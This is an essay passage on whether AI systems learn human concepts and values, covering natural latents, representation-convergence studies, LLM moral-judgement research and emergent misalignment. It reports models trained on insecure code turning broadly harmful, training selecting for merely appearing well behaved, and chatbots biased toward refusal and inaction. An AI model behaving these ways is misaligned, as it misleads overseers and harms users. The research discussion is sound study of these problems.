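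Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two thermometers but explain them with different latent variables, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable must determine the value of Alice's. Bob may never have heard of temperature and think only about the average speed of molecules. But his variable must account for everything the two readings have in common, and each reading reveals the temperature. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can therefore work out the temperature.

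They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either reading as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's concept must therefore be recoverable from each reading alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. If the thermometers could be wrong by up to 7 degrees, with every error in that range equally likely, a reading between 23 and 27 would fit either temperature. This would happen with two readings in seven, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.29 bits. Alice and Bob could reduce this uncertainty by treating five separate readings at each end as a single observation. All five would be ambiguous about once in 500 times, so the average uncertainty would fall to 0.002 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping.

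They work through another approximate case, in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. She starts by assuming that every possible bias is equally likely. The second batch usually reveals which side won the first, leaving an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are nearly fair, for which either side is almost equally likely to win.

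The same could happen with a concept that people share with an AI. The guarantee limits the average disagreement, so people and the AI could agree almost perfectly overall and still disagree about most borderline cases. The average also weights each case by its probability, and a molecular smile would have had almost no probability when Hibbard made his proposal. The partial-comprehension claim could therefore be true even of a concept that is very nearly a natural latent.

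The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob's version of the concept is easy to find. If he tracks every molecule in one half of the tank, he knows enough to calculate the temperature, but he may have no single variable for it. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that he probably would. No variable that satisfies mediation contains less information than a natural latent, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use one. This argument plausibly applies to both brains and neural networks, since neither can track every molecule.

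### "Alignment By Default"

Wentworth had already applied the idea to human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He asked whether ordinary deep learning might produce an AI with good goals even if nobody discovered a special method for it.

Wentworth again used trees as his example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the trees but has no simple label for them. Neural networks trained on prediction often do have one, such as a single neuron or a direction in their activations, across a variety of designs and training data. Wentworth thought the same would happen with the concept of a human. He expected human values to be part of that concept, much as a branching pattern is part of the concept of a tree. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

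Developers would then train the system further on data about what people want. This data would only be a proxy for human values, but a network that already represented those values could score well by using that representation. The data would have to be good enough for this to work, yet noisy enough that the network wouldn't score even better by learning exactly how the developers had collected it. Wentworth wasn't sure that any data could be both.

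He gave this stage a 10–20% chance of success if the network did represent human values simply, and the whole path about a 10% chance. His main worry was that developers would try many kinds of training and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which would favour systems that were good at appearing well behaved. So he was fairly optimistic that the AI would have the right concept, and most of his doubt was about what it would pursue.

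That optimism depends on human values being natural abstractions, much as trees are. Wentworth later said that the post had failed to distinguish human values from their inputs, the things people care about. He believes the inputs are natural abstractions, and has raised his estimate for this to at least 85%, but he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. For instance, an AI might share a parent's concepts of a child and a forest but have no natural concept of how the parent would weigh one against the other.

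This narrower claim is easier to defend, but people also care about happiness and life, which were Yudkowsky's best examples of unnatural categories.

Another participant in these discussions separated two meanings of the claim that human values are natural. Most alien civilisations would probably have a concept of a sphere, but they would need a concept of the exact shape of a human body only if they met us. Human values are probably more like the body than the sphere. An AI that deals with people would learn about human values, but it wouldn't adopt them as its own just by being intelligent.

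The conditions for a natural latent suggest which parts of human values such an AI would learn most easily. If the observations are the behaviour of different people, the fact that people avoid pain passes the redundancy test, because almost anyone's behaviour reveals it. The exact boundary of life fails, because Terri Schiavo's husband and parents would have given different answers. If the observations are instead one person's behaviour at different times, more of that person's particular values would pass, but a consideration that has never affected anything the person said or did would still fail. The hypothesis therefore gives the most reason to expect an AI to learn the familiar core of a value, and the least reason to expect it to learn the untested edges, where the partial-comprehension claim predicts mistakes.

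An AI might not need a full concept of human values if a simpler one worked well enough. Wentworth thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions, though he wasn't very confident. He agreed with Soares that human versions of these concepts may be natural only in a world where most minds are human.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth tried to identify the smallest difference in belief that would explain most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter. Wentworth quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky had called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

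Wentworth thought that if this were right, a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable. In the extreme case, human concepts would have no faithful translation into the AI's terms, so nobody could give it reliable instructions. Even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted that concept and used fewer resources. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right at 10–20%.

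Yudkowsky replied that he expected some overlap, and wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was the concept "easy to understand", which an AI with nothing like human effort might lack. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He considered human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

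Yudkowsky and Wentworth's disagreement about concepts is mainly over values and other reflective concepts, not things like trees and electrons. This fits what a former MIRI researcher recalled in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. She had thought ontology identification was hard and critical, while Yudkowsky expected ordinary progress in AI to solve it because carbon atoms are a stable concept. Still, Wentworth's guess was a fair reading of the passage he quoted, which makes a much broader claim than Yudkowsky's reply.

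Reflective concepts are closely related to unnatural categories. Whether a textbook is easy to understand doesn't depend only on its words, just as whether cyanide is a poison doesn't depend only on its chemistry. The line between reflective and other concepts is unclear. One list in the discussion classed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. A reader objected to "marriage" because, after an annulment and a legal divorce, a Catholic priest might say that a couple had never been married, while others would say they had.

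Several readers replied to Yudkowsky that predicting people requires learning how their minds work. One, who tries to anticipate what a young cousin will care about as an adult, expected an AI that predicts people to need a similar idea of how their values develop. Wentworth made a related point about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does, but thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for predicting humans. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility isn't really reflective.

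This is a good answer to the question of whether an AI could have these concepts in its world model. But an AI could predict people well without using their concepts in its own plans. One reader compared this to an adult who understands how a four-year-old divides the world into good and evil people, but would never use that division to reform a government.

Wentworth's illustration was an AI that models everything as quantum fields. It could work out which sounds from its speaker would achieve its goal without thinking in terms of words or people. Another participant imagined developers training such an AI to predict a philosopher's judgements. It might do this by predicting the sound waves in one part of his room. Once he has left, the sound waves there no longer reflect his opinions, and the AI has learned nothing that would let it predict what he would have said.

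No real system could do these calculations, and representing the philosopher's beliefs would probably use less of a model's limited capacity. Another reader argued that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't understand our textbooks either, so it would have to rediscover science by slow experiment. If it shared enough concepts to learn our science, he thought, it could learn our values too. His argument works well against the claim that translation would fail completely, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's later position that an AI could share our concept of an electron and still lack our concept of what is easy or good.

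Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue what its builders intend. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. His plan, as quoted in the discussion of *The Plan 2025 Update*, is to understand AI systems well enough to look through their internal concepts for a good target, and then redirect their search towards it. The plan depends on the systems having at least one suitable concept.

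### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite research on neural networks and everyday evidence that minds share concepts. For example, babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all the concepts that fit those examples.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known such research, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Much of the early work on the subject had looked only at computer vision, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), but Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models.

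Different networks represent their inputs as lists of numbers that can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network represents similarly. If a vision model gives similar lists to pictures of an apple and an orange, a language model that agrees with it will give similar lists to the words "apple" and "orange". They found that larger and more capable models agreed more, and suggested that this happens because few representations are good for many tasks at once. They also noted that agreement can't be complete, since a picture shows whether an apple is red or green and the word "apple" doesn't.

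Some of the apparent convergence came from the method of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They showed that networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers can get higher similarity scores even on unrelated data. Networks with more layers can also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

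To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the score each time. They then counted only similarity above a threshold that the shuffled scores would rarely exceed. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The table shows how closely the language models' similarity to vision models tracked their ability, before and after the correction.

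| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape, after lining the two up | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that better models increasingly match in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. The table's figures show a trend, and a correlation of 0.85 doesn't mean that the models share 85% of their neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

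The correction weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it weakens the idea of a single shared model of reality. Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's even if they disagree about distances. Alice might represent 20 and 30 degrees as close together and Bob might represent them as far apart, but either could still work out the temperature from the other's variable.

Agreement about neighbours may also be coarser than it looks. It collapses when researchers use larger sets of items, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) took as a sign that models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the collapse at least partly to the measure, because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger set. In a set of 1,000 pictures, for instance, the ten closest to a robin might be other birds, and two models could easily agree on them. In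 a set of a million, all ten might be robins in similar poses, and the models might pick different ones. That disagreement would be a poor reason to doubt that both models have the concept of a robin.

All these models learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. They may agree because of how the world is, as Wentworth's hypothesis requires, or because humans produced all their data. Either explanation would be encouraging for an AI trained on human data. But if the agreement comes mostly from the data, it might not extend to an AI that learned mainly from its own experiments.

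### Grouping birds and grading them

Agreement between two networks doesn't show that either agrees with people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with results from classic 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical items were of their categories. A robin is a very typical bird, for example, and a bandage is at best a marginal item of clothing. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and clothing.

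Shani and colleagues used a standard program to group the models' representations of the items, then compared the groups with the human categories. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model beat chance, and the average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. Size mattered little, with BERT-large (340 million parameters) scoring 0.60 and matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In one model they followed through training, most of this agreement appeared within the first tenth of the process.

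The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical each item was. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. BERT reached 0.38, but most models of the kind used in chatbots were below 0.15. The layers that best separated categories were generally worse at ranking the items within them.

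The partial-comprehension claim predicts this pattern, in which models get the broad categories right but have a poor sense of which members are central and which are marginal. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the distance between two words inside a model is a crude measure of what the model has learned about them. A chatbot might consistently rank a robin above a penguin as a typical bird, even if its representation of "robin" were no closer to that of "bird" than that of "penguin" was. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal representations, so they couldn't test the leading commercial models of the time. They also found no correlation between their measure of how efficiently models compress concepts and the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge.

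### Agreement on average and disagreement at the edges

Two models can have a high similarity score and still disagree seriously about a few things. Suppose a picture of a molecular smile is added to a set of 1,023 ordinary pictures. One model puts it among the smiles and the other among the molecules, so they have no neighbours in common for that picture. If they agree perfectly about everything else, their average agreement falls by only about 0.1 percentage points, plus a small effect from changes to other pictures' neighbour lists, which is too little to notice in a graph of 204 pairs of models.

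The choice of test items therefore matters as much as the choice of model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that similarity scores in general depend on the comparison data as well as on the models. It also reports no consensus about what the models are converging to.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that two systems can have similar internal structures without representing the same thing. It connects this to the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what makes a thought mean one thing and not another. If both horses and badly lit cows make someone think "horse", it isn't obvious why the thought means "horse" and not "horse or badly lit cow". Similarly, a network's response to smiles might mean "smile" or "smile or molecular smile".

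A study of the partial-comprehension claim would have to deliberately include marginal items and report their results separately. The psychology data that Shani and colleagues collected would be a good place to start, since one of the original experiments also recorded how certain people were that each item belonged in its category. Researchers could ask people and models the same direct questions, such as whether a bandage is clothing, then check whether they disagree more about the items that people found doubtful. They would also need unfamiliar items that people classify with confidence, since a model that disagrees with most people about a bandage isn't clearly wrong.

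## How language models draw moral boundaries

Researchers have asked language models thousands of moral questions, most of them about everyday life. According to the partial-comprehension claim, models will do well on these and worse on cases unlike anything in their training data. Researchers have very little evidence about how models handle those unfamiliar cases.

### Everyday wrongs

Early systems could give badly wrong answers even to easy moral questions. Delphi, a program the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021 to judge any situation people typed in, became notorious for approving of genocide if it made everybody happy. Around the same time, researchers began using ETHICS, a large collection of short scenarios labeled by human judges, to measure how often a model's verdicts matched people's.

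In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new human judgements of 500 scenarios from ETHICS. Three people judged each scenario, deciding whether an act was morally wrong, whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable, or whether someone's behaviour showed a particular trait. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority judgement 88 to 89% of the time. They matched it most often on whether ordinary acts were wrong (91 to 94%) and less often on fairness and character (82 to 88%).

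Any two of the human judges agreed 88% of the time. This doesn't mean the models did as well as a person, because a majority is usually easier to agree with than one individual. If every judge picked one of two answers, 88% agreement implies that all three judges agreed on about 82% of the scenarios and that the average judge was in the majority about 94% of the time. The 94% figure is inflated because each judge's own vote counts toward the majority. The leading models' verdicts were probably a little less typical than an average person's. ETHICS has also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of these scenarios.

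Machidon and colleagues also required judges who called an act wrong to choose one or more of ten principles that explained why, such as harm, justice or keeping promises. If one judge chose harm and justice and another chose harm and respect, they shared one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. For some other questions, judges chose a single reason, and the researchers counted how often two judges chose the same one.

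| Reasons for the verdict | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an act wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Main reason an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Main reason a treatment is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The models' reasons were more like each other's than like people's. But people also differed a lot from each other, so a person and a model agreed only somewhat less than two people did. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what produced its verdict.

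The difference in reasons could still matter in unfamiliar cases. Two judges may agree that it's wrong to lie to a friend, one because it hurts the friend and the other because it breaks trust. They will disagree about a harmless lie that nobody will ever discover. The same problem arises with the imaginary labellers who sorted ancient Greeks identically but had different ideas of death.

### Which people the models agree with

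A model may agree with a majority of three judges in one study but not with people in general. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Among each company's models, the larger and more capable ones were further from the American average.

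Americans disagree about how much authority and sanctity matter, and the models' answers are closer to what American liberals tend to say. The average answer of people who disagree is a poor standard for correctness, so a larger model may have moved away from it without misunderstanding anyone.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with surveys from many countries and found that no model matched local opinion well in all of them. Some models matched it closely in many countries, while the judgments of some large models had no correlation with it or even a negative one.

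The models' answers also tend not to reflect people's disagreements. In *Who Owns That?* (2026), people and 24 versions of language models divided ownership of something among several claimants in each of 42 scenarios. The models' answers were broadly like people's, but varied only about a third as much from model to model as people's did from person to person. Each model also tended to divide ownership more evenly than people did. If some people would give everything to the finder and others would give everything to the original owner, a model that divides ownership between the two isn't obviously wrong, but anyone using its answers to learn what people think would miss how strongly they disagree.

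### Changing the words of the question

Two people may describe the same quarrel to a language model in quite different words. If the model has a stable representation of who was in the wrong, its verdict should rarely depend on the wording.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They concluded that some published findings about the moral views of language models did not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the results.

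*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) describes a much larger test, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Another model had rewritten the dilemmas in ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged.

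| Change | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| None (the model judged the same text three times) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Small edits, such as a different location or an irrelevant extra sentence | 7.5% |
| Retelling from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
| A different format for the answer, such as explanation before verdict | About 32% |

The small edits therefore made little difference beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. The retellings had a larger effect, but besides changing the narrator's voice, they removed signs that the story came from a forum with its own customs. The researchers also worded their question to suit each version, and a model might reasonably treat a request for the forum's verdict differently from a request for ethical advice.

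The figure for different formats probably exaggerates how unstable the models would be in ordinary use, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a smaller sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, including the least stable one, that nobody was to blame. Verdicts changed most often in doubtful cases, where a model was already inconsistent when it read the same text again.

Some of the changed verdicts may have been sensible. Models tended to assign the narrator more blame when a rewrite added a remark such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". A human reader might well do the same, because a habit of overreacting is relevant to who caused a quarrel. The extra blame is harder to justify when the rewrite added only that most friends thought the narrator had overreacted, although friends who know both parties may be right.

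Newer models seem to change their moral verdicts less often when a scenario is simply paraphrased. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept their verdict in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. With so few pairs, the true rates could be about 20 percentage points lower. Another test changed only the demographic group of a person in the story. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three of ten scenarios when it answered immediately, but in one when it reasoned first.

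Models also give unreliable answers to questions that aren't about morality. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The best five models answered correctly 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four closely related versions of a question correctly.

### Consistent but no wiser

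Developers can train a model to be more consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement. A judge who always believes whoever speaks to her will give the same verdict however the speaker words the story, but she will give the opposite verdict when the other side tells theirs.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) studied a model trained to keep its verdict when the order of presentation changed. After the training, the order rarely changed its verdict. But when each party to a conflict told the story in turn, the model still sided with both 44% of the time, compared with 45% before the training. It also became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem.

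Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt made the untrained model about as consistent as the training did, and the rate at which it sided with both parties fell to 27%. Each remedy improved one kind of stability, but with the examples the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

A model that gives different answers about a case as doubtful as Terri Schiavo's isn't necessarily making a mistake. Giving the same wrong answer to a clear case every time, however the case is worded, would be a more serious failure, and consistency tests can't detect it.

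### Whether people are any steadier

People's moral judgements also depend on the order and wording of questions. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in models.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested people and models on the same dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. In their first study, 285 Americans and several models considered 22 dilemmas. In some, a person had to choose between self-interest and the common good, and the models were more altruistic than people. In the others, either breaking or keeping a moral rule might produce the better result. In these, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Dolan (2025), in *New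 research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this preference for inaction didn't depend on whether the action would break a moral rule.

Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" whichever way the researchers put the question. Such a model might tell a nurse that she shouldn't report a colleague's mistake, then say no again if she asked whether she should keep quiet about it. On dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two ways of asking, according to 404 Media. The four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

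People were therefore steadier than these models in at least this respect. Still, we can learn little from the result about what the models understood. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several versions of Llama 3.1. The version with extra training as a chatbot had both biases, but the version that had only learned to predict text had neither, as Dolan describes. A third version, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, didn't have them either. Maier attributed the biases to companies' efforts to make chatbots behave in ways that the companies and their users approved of.

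A chatbot's "no" can therefore be a poor guide to its concept of wrongdoing, because its developers may have taught it to hold back without changing what it learned from text. The text-predicting version's verdicts didn't lean towards inaction or towards "no", but they may still have been poor. The four models compared with people were also old by the end of 2026.

### Small changes that ought to matter

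A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its verdict when a detail should change it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this by changing a few words or letters in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier experiments, so that each meant something different. For instance, one scenario in which a person cuts off an elder's beard to shame him was altered by changing "shame" to "shave".

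People gave an average rating of 2.56, on the moral side of the scale, to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the person instead paid off debts before buying food for their children, the rating fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated the two almost the same, at 3.70 and 3.81.

This looks a lot like partial comprehension. The original scenario was familiar and may have been in the training data, and the model also approved of a new case that was superficially similar. But the model may have just misread the scenario, and a larger one might have noticed the hungry children. If asked directly whether parents should let their children go hungry to pay a debt early, the same small model might well say no. People's ratings of the altered scenario also varied widely, so it isn't one of the clear cases that the partial-comprehension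 claim needs.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' choices in moral dilemmas with the proportion of people who made each choice, then varied the context. Models that matched people on the original dilemmas often shifted as people did when the context changed. Some that matched poorly at first also shifted in the same direction as people. A good score on a standard set of dilemmas therefore only imperfectly predicts how a model will judge slightly different ones.

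### A model that stopped reading in 1930

A modern language model is trained on so much text that it's hard to find a moral case absent from its training data. Researchers also can't remove what the model has learned from that text. Telling it to answer as though it were 1930 doesn't reliably keep what it learned from later text out of its answers.

An early project, *ProgressGym* (2024), presented 18 historical models and a set of challenges for AI, including anticipating moral progress. It built the models by further training Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, on writing from the past nine centuries. Other researchers have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. The same method, with a cut-off of 1990, would produce the kind of model Soares wanted for the test he proposed to Barnett.

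*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930. The study mainly tested whether talking to Talkie would lower volunteers' opinion of the morals of a century ago. That opinion fell much further among the 121 volunteers who talked to Talkie than among the 119 who talked to GPT-5.5. To run the experiment, the researchers also needed Talkie's verdicts on moral questions that pollsters asked after 1930.

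The researchers chose 12 survey questions, eight from Gallup polls that began between 1936 and 1969 and four from a survey of Americans that began in 1972. They rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence on topics such as contraception, the death penalty or a married woman taking a paid job although her husband can support her. Talkie and GPT-5.5 completed each sentence 25 times with a verdict and a reason. The researchers generally used the more common verdict.

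Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to 10 of the 12 questions. For example, Talkie's answers described spanking a misbehaving child as justifiable and predicted that interracial marriages would fail because racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage". In 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without giving a position, so the researchers had to restrict it to two kinds of answer.

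*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a similar result for two models trained on Polish text from before 1918. They continued a newspaper phrase about "the Jewish question" with the antisemitic commentary of the period. The paper treats this as evidence that the models had learned what their sources were like. Because the phrase named the topic, the sample shows only that a prompt can draw out such writing, not how often the models would produce it unprompted.

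These models show that training on old text produces old opinions, but they hardly test the claim that some considerations leave no trace in the training data. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people before 1930 would have understood. People in the 1920s argued about contraception, abortion and the death penalty, so Talkie's training data contained plenty of evidence about what its sources thought. Its answers differ from GPT-5.5's mostly because public opinion changed, not because new technology raised cases its sources had never considered. Yakura and colleagues also looked for contested questions, and found some of them by searching for survey items on which opinion had moved a long way, so ten disagreements out of 12 is a much higher rate than one should expect for moral questions in general.

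Talkie's verdicts should at least match the opinions of its own time, even if they differ from those of 2026. There were no opinion polls of this kind before 1930, so Yakura and colleagues compared the verdicts with the oldest Gallup result for each question. Talkie matched the majority on five of the eight questions, and random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because some of the polls date from the 1960s, when opinion might already have changed.

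One misunderstanding came closer to the original worry. When the researchers asked Talkie to judge a woman who ends a pregnancy, it took the phrase to mean giving birth. A modern reader would not have noticed the ambiguity, just as Yudkowsky's programmers did not notice that their examples left out the size of a paperclip. But the researchers discovered the mistake by reading Talkie's answer, and they corrected it by adding the word "deliberately".

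To really test the claim about shadows, researchers would have to describe to a model like Talkie a situation that could not arise until after its training text ends, and that nearly everyone now judges the same way. Organ transplants would be a good choice. Surgeons first transplanted a heart from one person to another in 1967. Researchers could explain the operation in plain words, then ask the model whether a man who receives a stranger's heart is still married to his wife, or whether he has inherited the stranger's debts. They could then try harder cases, such as a body that a machine keeps breathing after the brain has died. No published study seems to have done this with any historical model.

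Talkie might well answer the easy questions correctly, since old text includes thought experiments such as John Locke's, from the 1690s, about a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body. Wrong answers would be harder to interpret. Talkie is much smaller than the leading models and sometimes has trouble with long conversations, so it might have failed to follow the description.

### One concept of good and bad, or several?

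A model's mistake about the boundary of one value would matter less if its other values could correct it. A model with the wrong idea of happiness might still object to forcing electrodes into people's brains because it had the right idea of consent. Whether this would work depends partly on how closely the model's moral concepts are connected.

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found evidence of a single broad concept of right and wrong in BERT, an early language model. The researchers took BERT's numerical representations of phrases about things people should and shouldn't do, and found the direction along which they varied most. That direction largely separated the dos from the don'ts. The researchers hadn't yet investigated how added context affects the result, as when "killing" becomes "killing time".

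*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews later studies in which simple probes could pick out different moral foundations, the broad kinds of moral concern such as care and loyalty, from a model's middle layers. According to the review, these representations can also be brittle. Models sometimes endorse a principle and then contradict it when judging a particular case, or change their justifications to suit the user's perceived identity.

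A model can have a broad moral concept and several narrower ones at the same time. Finding a direction between good and bad with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that direction. Researchers can learn more about whether it does by changing one part of the model's behaviour and seeing what else changes.

### Insecure code and general bad behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident what they called emergent misalignment. They trained language models on examples in which a model's answer contained code with a security flaw. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, although it appeared in only some of their answers.

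They also trained models on two comparison sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that a user had asked for as teaching material. Neither had the same effect, so neither further training on code nor the insecure code itself was enough to produce the bad behaviour. It mattered whether the examples made the code look like a harmful thing to give someone.

This is strong evidence that models connect different kinds of wrongdoing. Nobody told the models that slipping a flaw into someone's program was related to other wrongs, such as giving dangerous advice. A person would see the connection at once, because both betray someone who asked for help.

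Yudkowsky, who had expected AI to have trouble with this kind of concept, wrote on social media in February 2025 that he wouldn't have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He took it to suggest that training had linked many good things, even writing secure code, in one central preference. If that is right, developers who train a model to behave well in some situations may improve its behaviour in many others. The same connection also means that a narrow fault in the training data can make the model behave badly much more widely.

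Later work on the models' internal activations supported the idea of a shared cause. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in one misaligned model's activations and used it to suppress bad behaviour in other models, including some that had learned it from different data. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features resembling a "toxic persona" that also influenced how badly a model behaved.

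The second finding suggests a different explanation from Yudkowsky's. Language models are trained on text by many kinds of people, and training on insecure code may have taught the model to write as a malicious person would. It would then produce other things such a person might say, even though its own concept of good and bad hadn't changed.

Another possible explanation is that the extra training wore away the good behaviour that developers had added earlier, as the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* suggests. On this view, a model has harmful tendencies from its original training, and further training can make them reappear. The comparison with secure code is evidence against the simplest version, in which any further training would have this effect. But insecure code might be especially effective at removing restraint, so erosion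 could still be part of the explanation.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking a misaligned model to judge other people's conduct. If training had reversed its concept of good and bad, it should approve of fraud and cruelty whoever commits them. If it had only taken on a malicious character, it should still be able to recognise fraud as wrong when marking an ethics exam. The test wouldn't be conclusive, since a malicious character might lie when marking.

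Even a single, well-connected concept of goodness would leave much of the partial-comprehension claim unsettled. The experiments show that a model connects insecure code with other things that nearly everyone recognises as harmful, nearly all of which writers have condemned many times. They don't show whether the model would classify a new kind of case, such as a permanently blissful person with an electrode in her brain, as good or bad. If it classified her case wrongly, the connections that spread good behaviour from one situation to another might also spread that mistake.

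## What happens when a learned concept is optimised

A model that correctly judges the cases researchers choose may still be wrong about the case it rates highest, because a search for that case tends to find whichever flaw in the model's concept raises the rating most.

### Normal faces and the "faciest possible thing"

Yudkowsky argued that leaving one component out of an AI's values, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but that trained systems don't make that kind of mistake. She looked at a website of computer-generated portraits and found almost nothing wrong with them, though she had once seen a face made of neon green goo.

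She wrote that a person who lists human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face may forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, which shrink further with more data. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does. She made an exception for training that accidentally produces an AI that only pretends to have the intended values.

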